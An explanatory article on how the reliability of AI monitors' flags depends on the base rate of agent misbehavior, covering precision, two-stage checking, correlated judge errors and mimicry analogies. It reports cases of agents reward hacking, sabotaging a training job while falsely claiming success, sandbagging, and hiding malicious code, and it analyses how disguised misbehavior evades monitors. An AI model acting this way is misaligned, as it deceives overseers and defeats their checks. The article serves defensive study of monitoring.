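# Why the reliability of AI monitors' flags depends on how often AI systems misbehave

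## What a monitor's flag says and what it leaves open

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks on their own, such as editing files, running commands, starting experiments and sending messages, sometimes for hours without a person watching. Their developers want to know when an agent cheats, does damage or hides something. Nobody can read everything the agents do, so developers give most of the reading to other AI models, called monitors. A monitor reads the transcript of an agent's run (the instructions, actions, outputs and, where available, the agent's written reasoning) and flags what looks like misbehavior for a closer look. AI companies, outside organizations and governments already use such monitors during training, testing and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

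The share of a monitor's flags that are wrong depends partly on the quality of the monitor and partly on how common misbehavior is among the transcripts it reads. The same monitor, with the same settings, can therefore raise flags that are mostly right in one company's traffic and mostly wrong in another's.

One reason to use machines for this is the number of transcripts. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched roughly 481 million transcripts after learning that Claude had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. A first automated scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. A person reading one transcript a minute, day and night, would need about 900 years to read the full set and about 17 years to read the 9.2 million.

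People also stop paying attention. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, while an automated classifier blocked the same commands 89% of the time. The testers were not working on their own code and may have cared less than an engineer with a real database at risk. But their refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests, which indifference alone would not explain.

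### What monitors look for

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the test or the task instead of doing the work. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), models rewrote the tests or the scoring code, or obtained the stored answer that the scorer checked their work against. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces reasoning that an OpenAI model wrote during training. In that reasoning, which ends with "Let's hack," the model writes that the tests only call its program and check what it returns, so it plans to return "success" without running anything.

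Sabotage is deliberate damage by an agent to its own work or someone else's. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simulated AI laboratory as a research agent that had objected to an experiment. The experiment was meant to remove certain internal representations from a model during training. Gemini planted a file of zeros where the training job would look for the data on what to remove. The job ran for three hours and removed nothing, but Gemini reported that the job had completed successfully. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would elicit such behavior, so the case illustrates what sabotage can look like but doesn't show how often it happens.

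An agent is sandbagging when it deliberately performs below its ability. For example, an agent asked to search a program for security holes might find one and report that there are none. Sandbagging is the hardest kind of misbehavior to see in a transcript. A reward hack is visible in the code, but many forms of sandbagging probably never show up in the output, as METR noted when it released *MALT* (2025), a dataset of agent transcripts. The transcript can then look exactly like one from an honest failure.

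Evasion is misbehavior that an agent hides from the monitor or makes look like ordinary work, and it can accompany any of the other kinds. In tests run by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, an agent with access to the live internet offered an open-source project a genuine bug fix with malicious code hidden inside, then used a second account to fake approval for the change, as the security blog ai.rud.is recounts in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* uses the term more narrowly, counting as "monitor evasion" only cases where an agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission, such as by switching off a log.

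A monitor can also fail when the agent hides nothing. In one of the break-ins that prompted the big search, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing that its environment was simulated. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but it also found that its newer monitors for reviewing such runs afterwards would have missed this one, because the agent's reasoning would have led them to treat the run as having no real consequences.

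### From transcript to reviewer

Suppose an agent is asked to make a slow program faster. It fails, edits the timing code so that the program appears fast, and reports success. Its transcript then enters the monitoring pipeline, unless it is left out because companies read only a sample of some kinds of traffic.

The monitor first gives the transcript a suspicion score. Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026), for instance, uses monitors that rate the severity of a whole run from 1 to 10. The developer then chooses a threshold above which runs are flagged. If this run scores an 8, it is flagged with a threshold of 7 but not with a threshold of 8. A lower threshold catches more misbehavior but also flags more innocent work. We therefore can't say how good a monitor is until someone has set its threshold.

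A second filter may then discard the flag. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a second stage that discarded 95% of the flags from one of its monitors, and researchers who read about 50 transcripts a week from the whole pipeline. To test the second stage, the company added five transcripts from an internal attack exercise to a day's traffic, and four got through. Five transcripts are too few to estimate how often the stage discards real misbehavior, but it also discarded flags on two real incidents in which the model mistakenly deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage had flagged both, and the second probably dropped them because its designers had tuned it to more serious dangers. Whether those two flags were correct depends on what counts as misbehavior, though Anthropic did regard the deletions as a clear violation of what the users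 wanted.

Finally, a person decides whether the flagged run is a problem and what to do about it, and that person can also be wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms. Those flags concerned faulty training tasks rather than single transcripts, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

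All of this happens after the agent has acted. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* calls this offline monitoring, and it suits some dangers better than others. Redwood Research's *Blocking live failures with synchronous monitors* distinguishes detection, which aims to learn about misbehavior and prevent more of it, from prevention, which aims to stop the harm from a particular action. If an agent plants a hidden entry point in some code, a flag the next day is as useful as an immediate one, provided nobody has used the entry point yet. But a flag the next day is too late if the agent has copied a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to an outside server. To prevent that sort of harm, the monitor has to check each action before it runs and be able to stop it.

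In Claude Code's auto mode, a fast first stage gives a yes or no on each action that could do real harm and errs toward blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about the actions the first one flagged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the second stage cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 actions from employees' real sessions. On 52 real actions that had overstepped what the user wanted, it also raised the share that slipped through from 6.6% to 17%. The second stage could not have lowered this share, because it rechecks only flagged actions, so it can remove correct flags but can't add any that the first stage missed.

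A wrong block does little harm here, because the agent gets a refusal and usually finds another way. A person has to step in only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. In offline monitoring, a researcher has to spend time on each surviving false alarm. Offline monitoring also counts whole transcripts, while the blocking system counts individual actions. Even at a 0.4% error rate per action, a session in which the classifier checks 100 harmless actions would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrong block, if the errors were independent.

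### Counting right and wrong flags

Take 1,000 transcripts, 200 of which contain misbehavior, and a monitor that sorts them as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Innocent | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all transcripts that contain misbehavior: 200 of 1,000, or 20%.

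The rows of the table give two more rates. Sensitivity is the share flagged among transcripts that contain misbehavior, here 180 of 200, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share flagged among transcripts that don't, here 40 of 800, or 5%. Computing either rate requires already knowing which transcripts contain misbehavior.

A reviewer knows whether a transcript was flagged but not whether it contains misbehavior, so the figures that matter to them come from reading down the columns. Precision, the share of flagged transcripts that contain misbehavior, is 180 of 220, or 82%. The missed share, the share of unflagged transcripts that contain misbehavior, is 20 of 780, or 2.6%.

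The row figures and column figures are easy to mix up because their names sound alike. In the table, the false-positive rate is 5%, but 40 of the 220 flags, or 18%, are false. Likewise, the monitor misses 10% of the misbehaving transcripts, but only 2.6% of the transcripts it passes are misbehaving. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test for monitors built on language models, reports a miss rate and a false-alarm rate. Both are row figures, so a reviewer can't tell from them alone how likely a flag is to be correct.

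Sensitivity is the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Both are calculated from the same 180 correctly flagged transcripts. In this table, sensitivity is 180/200, or 90%, and precision is 180/220, or 82%, which are close enough that someone could confuse the two without noticing.

The same monitor becomes less precise when the agents behave better. If only 20 of the next 1,000 transcripts contain misbehavior, the monitor still catches 90% of them, or 18, and still flags 5% of the 980 innocent ones, or 49. Only 18 of the 67 flags are then correct, so precision falls from 82% to 27%. Bayes' rule gives the general formula. The share of unflagged transcripts that contain misbehavior also falls, to 2 of 933, or 0.2%.

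The example assumes that sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same when the base rate changes, but either could change too. If training removes the most obvious cheating first, the remaining cheating may be harder to detect, and sensitivity would then fall along with the base rate.

Developers often test monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts they construct to contain harmful actions. Because every transcript is an attack, the share flagged measures only the monitor's sensitivity to attacks of that sort. Adding innocent transcripts also yields a false-positive rate, but any precision calculated from the mixture depends on the proportions the testers happened to choose. Developers can also compare a monitor's flags with those of people. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently, but as GovAI points out, this means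 little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

To measure a monitor's precision on real traffic, people must review real flags and count how many are correct. Measuring the share of bad transcripts it misses takes longer, because someone has to read transcripts it didn't flag. In the second example, a reader sampling unflagged transcripts at random would have to read more than 400, on average, to find each bad one.

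Warning colors in animals present a similar problem. A bird that has learned to avoid yellow-and-black insects benefits as long as most of them are wasps. But harmless hoverflies have the same stripes, and the larger their share of the striped insects, the weaker the stripes are as evidence of a sting. Likewise, a monitor's flag is weaker evidence of misbehavior when a larger share of the flagged transcripts are innocent.

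## Theory: how the base rate sets the worth of a flag

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence. Here the evidence is a flag, and the probability is that the flagged transcript contains misbehavior. Call the base rate p, the monitor's sensitivity t and its false-positive rate f. Misbehaving transcripts make up a share p of the total and the monitor flags a share t of them, so correct flags amount to pt of all transcripts. Innocent transcripts make up the remaining 1 − p and the monitor flags a share f of those, so false flags amount to (1 − p)f. Precision is therefore:

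precision = pt / [pt + (1 − p)f]

Suppose a monitor has a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and 2% of the transcripts it reads contain misbehavior. It correctly flags 1.7% of all transcripts (85% of 2%) and wrongly flags 4.9% (5% of 98%). In total it flags 6.6% of transcripts, and 26% of those flags (1.7/6.6) are correct.

The rule is easier to apply with odds. The odds of misbehavior are the number of misbehaving transcripts for each innocent one, so a base rate of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Among flagged transcripts there are pt misbehaving ones for every (1 − p)f innocent ones, which gives:

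odds after a flag = odds before the flag × t/f

The last term, t/f, is the likelihood ratio. For this monitor it is 85/5, or 17. A flag therefore turns odds of 1 to 49 into odds of 17 to 49, which is a probability of 17/(17 + 49), or 26%, as before.

### One monitor at five base rates

The table applies this monitor to 100,000 transcripts at different base rates.

| Base rate | Flags | Correct flags | Precision | Missed share |
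|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 42,500 | 94% | 13.6% |
| 10% | 13,000 | 8,500 | 65% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 6,600 | 1,700 | 26% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 5,080 | 85 | 1.7% | 0.016% |
| 0.01% | 5,008 | 8 or 9 | 0.17% | 0.0016% |

A flag multiplies the odds of misbehavior by 17 in every row. At a base rate of 0.01%, a flag makes misbehavior about 17 times as likely, but the flagged transcript still almost certainly contains no misbehavior. Half of this monitor's flags are right when the base rate is about 5.6%, or odds of 1 to 17. Below that rate, most of its flags are wrong.

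The last column covers transcripts the monitor doesn't flag. The absence of a flag multiplies the odds of misbehavior by (1 − t)/(1 − f), here 15/95, or about a sixth. If half of all transcripts contain misbehavior, about one in seven unflagged transcripts still does. So as misbehavior becomes more common, a flag is more likely to be right, but an unflagged transcript is also more likely to be bad.

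When misbehavior is rare, even a bad monitor has a low missed share, so a low missed share doesn't mean that the monitor is good. At a base rate of 0.1%, this monitor has a missed share of 0.016%, but a monitor that never flagged anything would have a missed share of only 0.1%.

A flag's reliability depends on the base rate among transcripts like the flagged one, which can differ a lot from the overall average. Suppose a fifth of a company's traffic is difficult coding work, where 9.6% of transcripts contain misbehavior, and the rest is routine work, where 0.1% do. The overall base rate is 2%, and 26% of all flags are correct. If the monitor's error rates are the same in both kinds of work, 64% of the flags on coding work are correct, compared with 1.7% of those on routine work. A reviewer who read only the coding flags would read 38% of the flagged transcripts and find 96% of the misbehavior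 that the monitor had caught.

### Why false positives matter more when misbehavior is rare

At the same 2% base rate, raising the monitor's sensitivity from 85% to 100% lifts precision from 26% to only 29%. Lowering its false-positive rate from 5% to 1% instead lifts precision to 63%.

The likelihood ratio, t/f, explains the difference. Sensitivity can't exceed 100%, so raising it from 85% multiplies the ratio by at most 1.18 (100/85). Cutting the false-positive rate to a fifth multiplies the ratio by five, and further cuts can raise it without limit. At a base rate of 0.1%, perfect sensitivity would leave precision at 2%, while a false-positive rate of 0.1% would bring it to 46%.

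Pinterest faced this problem when it used a language model to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that if 0.1% of views are violations and the model wrongly labels 0.1% of the harmless ones, about half of the views it labels as violations are harmless. Pinterest's engineers therefore tune the model's prompt to minimize the false-positive rate while keeping sensitivity above a set minimum.

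A minimum sensitivity is needed because a monitor can gain precision by missing more misbehavior. If the developer raises our monitor's threshold so that sensitivity drops to 60% and the false-positive rate to 0.5%, precision at a base rate of 2% rises to 71%, but the monitor misses 40% of the misbehavior instead of 15%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful misses and false alarms are. When misbehavior is common, raising sensitivity does more than lowering the false-positive rate to reduce the share of unflagged transcripts that contain misbehavior. At a base rate of 50%, cutting the original monitor's false-positive rate to 1% lowers that share only from 13.6% to 13.2%, while raising its sensitivity to 95% lowers it to 5%.

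### Axelsson's intrusion alarms

This problem arose in computer security long before it arose with AI monitors. An intrusion detection system reads a network's activity logs and raises an alarm when something looks like a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson asked how accurate such a system must be for its alarms to deserve attention.

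He imagined a small site with a few dozen workstations that wrote a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records, or 0.002%, related to an intrusion. He then treated each group of ten records as one event, which gave 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions.

Suppose the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one innocent event in 100,000. The site then gets about one false alarm a day along with two real ones, and precision is 66%. If the detector catches only 70% of intrusions, which Axelsson thought more realistic, precision falls to 58%. But with a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, even a detector that catches every intrusion raises 100 false alarms a day, and its precision is about 2%.

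Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests of real detectors. Several had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. He estimated that on his imagined site, between one in 10 and one in 1,000 of their alarms would have been real. A few detectors came close to what he required, including the best one in a large test for DARPA, the US defense research agency. The comparison is rough because the tests used different traffic and units, and Axelsson assumed the number of intrusions rather than measuring it. His advice, which doesn't depend on the exact numbers, was to compare false alarms with the number of intrusions we expect to catch, not with the much larger number of innocent events.

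Intrusions are so rare on this site that hardly any of the events without an alarm would be intrusions, no matter how poor the detector. But a detector with 70% sensitivity would still miss about four intrusions a week. Even when missed failures are a tiny share of unflagged events, there can be enough of them to matter a great deal, especially if a single one could do serious harm.

Axelsson's base rate also depends on what he counted, as does the base rate of misbehavior among AI agents. Suppose 2% of transcripts contain misbehavior, every transcript has 100 actions, and each misbehaving transcript contains one bad action. Then only 0.02% of actions are bad. To match the sensitivity and precision of a monitor that judges whole transcripts, a monitor that judges single actions would need a false-positive rate about a hundred times lower.

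### Checking flags twice

Few monitors have a false-positive rate as low as one in 100,000, so developers commonly have a second monitor recheck the first one's flags, as Anthropic does.

Suppose the second monitor has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% on ordinary transcripts, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 8. If the two monitors err independently, their likelihood ratios multiply, and a transcript flagged by both has 17 × 8, or 136, times its original odds of misbehavior. At a base rate of 2%, requiring both flags raises precision from 26% to 74%. The sensitivities also multiply, so the pair catches 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%, of the misbehavior, less than either monitor alone.

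Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, simulated two-stage testing for COVID-19. Everyone takes a quick antigen test, with an assumed sensitivity of 70% and false-positive rate of 3%. Those who test positive then take a laboratory test, with an assumed sensitivity of 90% and false-positive rate of 2%. Together the tests have a sensitivity of 63% and a false-positive rate of 0.06%. Among 100,000 people of whom 20,000 are infected, adding the laboratory test cuts false positives from 2,400 to 48 but raises missed infections from 6,000 to 7,400. If only 50 of the 100,000 are infected, the same error rates give about 32 true positives and 60 false ones, so about two in three people who test positive twice are uninfected.

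These products are all valid only if the tests are conditionally independent. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues call this a strong assumption in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (2024). For monitors, it means that an innocent transcript wrongly flagged by the first monitor is no more likely than any other innocent transcript to be wrongly flagged by the second. That is hard to believe. If a company asks an agent to attack its own test server, the transcript will be full of attack code, and both monitors may mistake it for a real attack.

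Suppose the second monitor upholds 88% of the first monitor's correct flags and 40% of its false ones, instead of 80% and 10%. The second check's likelihood ratio is then only 88/40, or 2.2. The combined ratio falls from 136 to about 37, and precision at a 2% base rate falls from 74% to 43%.

*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, gives the general formulas. Write t₁ and f₁ for the first test's rates and t₂ and f₂ for the second's:

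combined sensitivity = t₁t₂ + c

combined false-positive rate = f₁f₂ + d

Here c and d are covariances, which measure how much the two tests tend to agree on sick animals and on healthy ones, respectively. Both are zero if the tests err independently. In the monitor example, c is 0.068 and d is 0.015. The extra agreement on misbehaving transcripts raises sensitivity by a tenth, from 68% to 74.8%. The extra agreement on innocent transcripts is smaller, but it quadruples the false-positive rate, from 0.5% to 2%, because the rate under independence, f₁f₂, was so small.

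AI models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found much the same with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent errors. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have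 an average correlation of r are equivalent to n / [1 + (n − 1)r] independent judges. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2.

Some of the shared errors probably come from items that people also disagree on, although Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall. Neither experiment had models look for misbehavior in agents' transcripts, so the exact figures may not carry over to monitors. But the results make it a poor default to assume that monitors' errors are independent.

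Buying the second monitor from another company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models were about as correlated across companies as within one. Errors were much less correlated between leading models and smaller open-weight models. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* recommends following a positive medical test with a different kind of test, since repeating the same one may repeat the same error. For an agent's transcript, the second stage could rerun the agent's code or inspect the files it changed, instead of having another model read the same text. This would also help against an agent whose written reasoning misleads every model that reads it.

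A developer can combine two monitors without assuming they are independent by measuring the second monitor's sensitivity and false-positive rate only on transcripts that the first has flagged. The likelihood ratio from those rates is the right one to multiply by 17.

### Estimating the base rate from the number of flags

Bayes' rule requires a base rate, which developers rarely know, and the share of transcripts flagged is a bad substitute for it. Our monitor flags 6.6% of transcripts when 2% contain misbehavior, and it would flag 5% if none did.

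We can correct for this if we know the monitor's error rates. The flag rate is the sum of correct and false flags:

flag rate = pt + (1 − p)f = f + p(t − f)

Solving for p gives:

p = (flag rate − f) / (t − f)

For our monitor, this is (6.6% − 5%)/(85% − 5%), or 2%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), and statisticians call it the Rogan-Gladen estimate. The developer can use it to estimate what share of transcripts contain misbehavior, but not to identify which ones.

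When misbehavior is rare, the estimate depends heavily on the false-positive rate, f. The same 6.6% flag rate implies a base rate of only 0.8% if f is really 6%, and 3.2% if f is 4%. An error of one percentage point in f can therefore lower or raise the estimate by more than half. The monitor's sensitivity, t, matters far less. If t were 75% or 95% instead of 85%, the estimate would be 2.3% or 1.8%, respectively.

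If f were 7%, the formula would give a negative base rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to an AI model's judgments, sets such estimates to zero. But an impossible result is also a warning. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, point out that it can mean the error rates are wrong or came from a population too different from the one under study. (Chance can also push an estimate below zero when the samples are small.)

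Developers have to estimate t and f from transcripts whose true status they know, and this adds uncertainty. Let n be the number of transcripts in the traffic, m the number of known misbehaving ones and r the number of known innocent ones. Edwards and colleagues give Rogan and Gladen's formula for the variance of the estimate, which in the present notation is:

variance = [flag rate × (1 − flag rate)/n + p² × t(1 − t)/m + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/r] / (t − f)²

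With 100,000 transcripts of traffic, 100 known misbehaving transcripts and 1,000 known innocent ones, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is about 0.85 percentage points, so the estimate of 2% could easily be off by 1.5 points. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 1,000 innocent transcripts, because p is small and the term for f has the largest weight. The developer would need about 71,000 known innocent transcripts to reduce that term's contribution to the standard error to 0.1 points.

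A health survey in East Africa had the same problem on a smaller scale. Of 225 pregnant participants who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. Edwards and colleagues corrected this figure using the test's error rates from another study, in which one of 32 uninfected people had tested positive. Their corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could have been near zero or well above the uncorrected 5.3%.

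Dobi and colleagues find the correction worth making at Pinterest only when the false-positive rate is at least about a tenth of the measured rate of violations, or when checks against human labels show a bias large enough to be mistaken for a real trend. For our monitor at a 2% base rate, f is three quarters of the flag rate, so the uncorrected figure would be useless.

The correction also fails for a monitor that can't tell misbehaving transcripts from innocent ones, because t then equals f and the formula divides by zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a real AI agent that took food and drink orders. Its automated quality check flagged none of 100 test conversations, so no formula could have recovered the defect rate from its flags. Human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in those conversations. A language model also scored the conversations, and in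 a larger set of 220 it noted a suspected bug in 125. But the developers had not connected those notes to the check, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

### Do the error rates stay fixed?

Everything so far assumes that t and f stay the same when p changes. At first sight this looks safe. Sensitivity depends only on misbehaving transcripts and the false-positive rate only on innocent ones, so adding more of either kind shouldn't change the rates. Medical textbooks often reason this way. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as "inherently stable," while granting that they can vary in practice. (Specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative, or 1 − f.)

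In medicine, a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with how common the disease is. *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests from 552 meta-analyses. Within each meta-analysis, it compared the quarter of studies where the disease was most common with the quarter where it was rarest. In the first group, the odds that a test caught a sick person were 1.47 times as high, and the odds that it cleared a healthy person were 0.47 times as high.

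If those ratios held for our monitor, its sensitivity would rise from 85% to 89%, but its false-positive rate would double from 5% to 10%, and its likelihood ratio would fall from 17 to about 9. If this happened while the base rate rose from 2% to 10%, precision would reach 50% instead of the 65% in the table. The monitor would flag 18% of transcripts, and a developer who still used the old error rates would estimate the base rate at 16% instead of 10%. These figures are only illustrative, because the quarters in the medical data don't correspond to fixed base rates. But they suggest that flags become more trustworthy as misbehavior becomes more common, though by less than the simple formula predicts.

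An earlier, smaller analysis of 23 meta-analyses found a significant link between prevalence and accuracy in about a third of them. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* reports that analysis's main result: specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each one-point rise in prevalence. The analysis found no consistent pattern for sensitivity, but Murad and colleagues suggest that it may have had too few studies to detect one.

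Prevalence probably doesn't change the tests directly. Murad and colleagues think it is partly a proxy for severity. A specialist clinic sees more people with the disease than a family doctor does, and its patients tend to be sicker, so their disease is easier to detect. Its healthy patients may also be harder to clear, since another doctor usually had some reason to send them there. Even for one disease, a test's accuracy can differ between groups of patients. *The spectrum effect* cites an exercise test for heart disease whose likelihood ratio was 17.0 in patients with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in those with higher blood pressure. At a base rate of 2%, a positive result would mean a 26% chance of disease in the first group and 7% in the second.

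Something similar happens when AI models judge the work of other models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the same judge mark two models' biology answers as correct or incorrect. The difference t − f, which is 0.80 for our monitor, was 0.53 for one model's answers and only 0.18 for the other's. Because the Rogan-Gladen formula divides by this difference, small mistakes in the error rates distort the result much more when the difference is small. In one comparison in the biology test, using the judge's error rates on one model's answers for both models gave a confident but wrong answer about which model was more accurate.

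Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the Rogan-Gladen estimate remains valid when the mix of correct and incorrect answers shifts. Their proof requires the judge's error rates to depend only on whether an answer is correct, so it doesn't contradict Fiedler. A developer can't assume that a monitor meets this condition when a new agent replaces an old one. Dobi and colleagues address this by regularly measuring their model's error rates on fresh samples of the traffic it is labeling. That takes more human labels than reusing old error rates, especially when misbehavior is rare, because a random sample may contain hardly any cases of it.

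The medical evidence is also a limited guide to AI agents because an agent, unlike a disease, may respond to monitoring by hiding what it does. If misbehavior became more common because agents had learned to hide it, sensitivity would fall as the base rate rose, the opposite of the pattern Murad and colleagues found.

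## Theory: what mimicry models add

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged transcript contains misbehavior. To decide whether that probability is high enough to act on, and where to set the monitor's threshold, a developer also has to consider how bad each kind of mistake would be. Biologists who study mimicry have worked on a similar problem for decades, because a bird that meets a striped insect has to weigh the chance of a sting against the chance of a meal.

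### How mimicry works

*Imperfect Mimicry and the Limits of Natural Selection* (Kikuchi and Pfennig, 2013) describes mimicry as one organism evolving to resemble another because the resemblance itself brings a benefit. In Batesian mimicry, named after the English naturalist Henry Walter Bates, an edible species copies the warning signal of defended prey (species that sting, taste bad or are poisonous). For example, some hoverflies have a wasp's stripes.

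A hoverfly's stripes protect it less when there are more hoverflies for each wasp. Suppose a bird can't tell the two apart. If there are three hoverflies for each wasp, a bird that attacks four striped insects gets three meals and one sting on average. The bird does better to leave striped insects alone only if a sting is more than three times as bad as a meal is good. With ten hoverflies for each wasp, a sting would have to be more than ten times as bad. Each extra hoverfly therefore weakens the protection of both the other hoverflies and the wasps.

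Gilbert (2005), in *The Evolution of Imperfect Mimicry*, points out that mimics can outnumber the defended prey they copy and still be safe if the defended prey is nasty enough, if the mimic makes a poor meal, or if the predator has other things to eat. Biologists had long assumed that mimics had to be rarer. Gilbert's conditions fit the arithmetic above. A worse sting makes attacking more harmful to the predator, and the predator loses less by leaving the insect alone if it is a poor meal or other food is plentiful.

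In Müllerian mimicry, several defended species share one warning signal. Suppose a young bird has to attack ten insects with a given pattern before it learns to avoid them. If ten equally common species share the pattern, each loses one insect on average instead of ten. A new species makes the shared signal more reliable if it has its own sting and less reliable if it is a Batesian mimic. Gilbert describes an intermediate case, which biologists call quasi-Batesian, where a mildly defended species can increase attacks on a strongly defended one that shares its pattern.

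An aggressive mimic is harmful but looks harmless or even attractive. Some female fireflies copy the mating signal of another species and eat the males that respond. A male that ignored every signal would be safe from the mimics but would never mate, so the mimicry can keep working as long as most signals come from real mates.

### Two ways to apply this to monitors

Batesian mimicry is a natural comparison for innocent transcripts that look like misbehavior, and aggressive mimicry for misbehavior that looks like ordinary work.

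| | False alarms as Batesian mimics | Evasion as aggressive mimicry |
|---|---|---|
| What the imitator resembles | Misbehavior | Ordinary work |
| The imitator | An innocent transcript | A misbehaving transcript |
| The monitor's error | False alarm | Miss |
| What loses value as imitators spread | A flag | The absence of a flag |

When false alarms are treated as the mimics, a flagged transcript of an authorized test attack is like a hoverfly, misbehaving transcripts are like wasps, and the features that lead the monitor to flag a transcript are like stripes. Precision corresponds to the share of striped insects that sting. At a base rate of 2%, the previous section's monitor raised almost three false alarms for each correct flag.

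Müllerian mimicry also has a counterpart in monitoring, which is a single flag that covers several kinds of misbehavior. Suppose 1% of transcripts contain reward hacking and another 1% contain sabotage. If a separate monitor looks for each, with a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 5%, about 15% of each monitor's flags are right. If a single monitor looked for both with the same error rates, about 26% of its flags would be right. The broader task might increase its false-positive rate, though, and reviewers would have to work out which kind of misbehavior each flag was about. There is also a quasi-Batesian risk that reviewers who mostly find petty shortcuts will stop treating the flag as urgent, even though it also covers serious sabotage.

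An agent that evades a monitor by mimicry makes its transcript resemble ordinary, harmless work. Suppose again that 2% of transcripts contain misbehavior, but that in half of these the misbehavior is disguised so well that the monitor flags them only 5% of the time, the same rate as for innocent transcripts. The monitor's sensitivity falls from 85% to 45%, and its precision falls from 26% to 16%. The share of unflagged transcripts that contain misbehavior rises from 0.3% to 1.2%. The monitor would be useless if all the misbehavior were disguised this well, because flagged transcripts would be no more likely than unflagged ones to contain misbehavior.

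This comparison works even if the agent has no human-like intention to deceive. The philosophical article *Deception as mimicry* (2023) argues that deception in general is a kind of mimicry. It defends a functional account of deception rather than one that starts from human deception and its more intellectual side.

Both comparisons are analogies that developers could test. If evasion works like aggressive mimicry, random samples of unflagged transcripts should contain more misbehavior as evasion spreads, even when the overall rate of misbehavior stays the same. If false alarms work like Batesian mimics, reviewers should respond less to the types of flag that are usually false, but the drop should be smaller where missing real misbehavior would be dangerous.

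### How a predator decides what to attack

Real birds can partly tell wasps from hoverflies. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions based on unclear evidence, covers this case. Oaten, Pearce and Smyth (1975), in *Batesian mimicry and signal detection theory*, applied it to mimicry, and Lynn (2005), in *Learning to avoid aposematic prey*, used it to explain the mistakes of inexperienced predators. (Aposematic prey is defended prey with a warning signal.)

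Insects can be lined up by appearance, with the most harmless-looking on the left. The edible ones form a bell curve, and the defended ones form another further right that overlaps the first. In Lynn's main example, the averages of the two curves are two standard deviations apart. The predator picks a threshold and attacks every insect to the left of it. Moving the threshold right brings more meals but also more stings, and the predator can't avoid this trade-off unless it gets better at telling the insects apart.

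To find the best threshold, we need a payoff for each outcome. Lynn's example gives the predator +1 for attacking an edible insect, −1 for attacking a defended one and 0 for leaving either alone. If a share e of the insects is edible, the average payoff per encounter is:

payoff = e × share of edible insects attacked − (1 − e) × share of defended insects attacked

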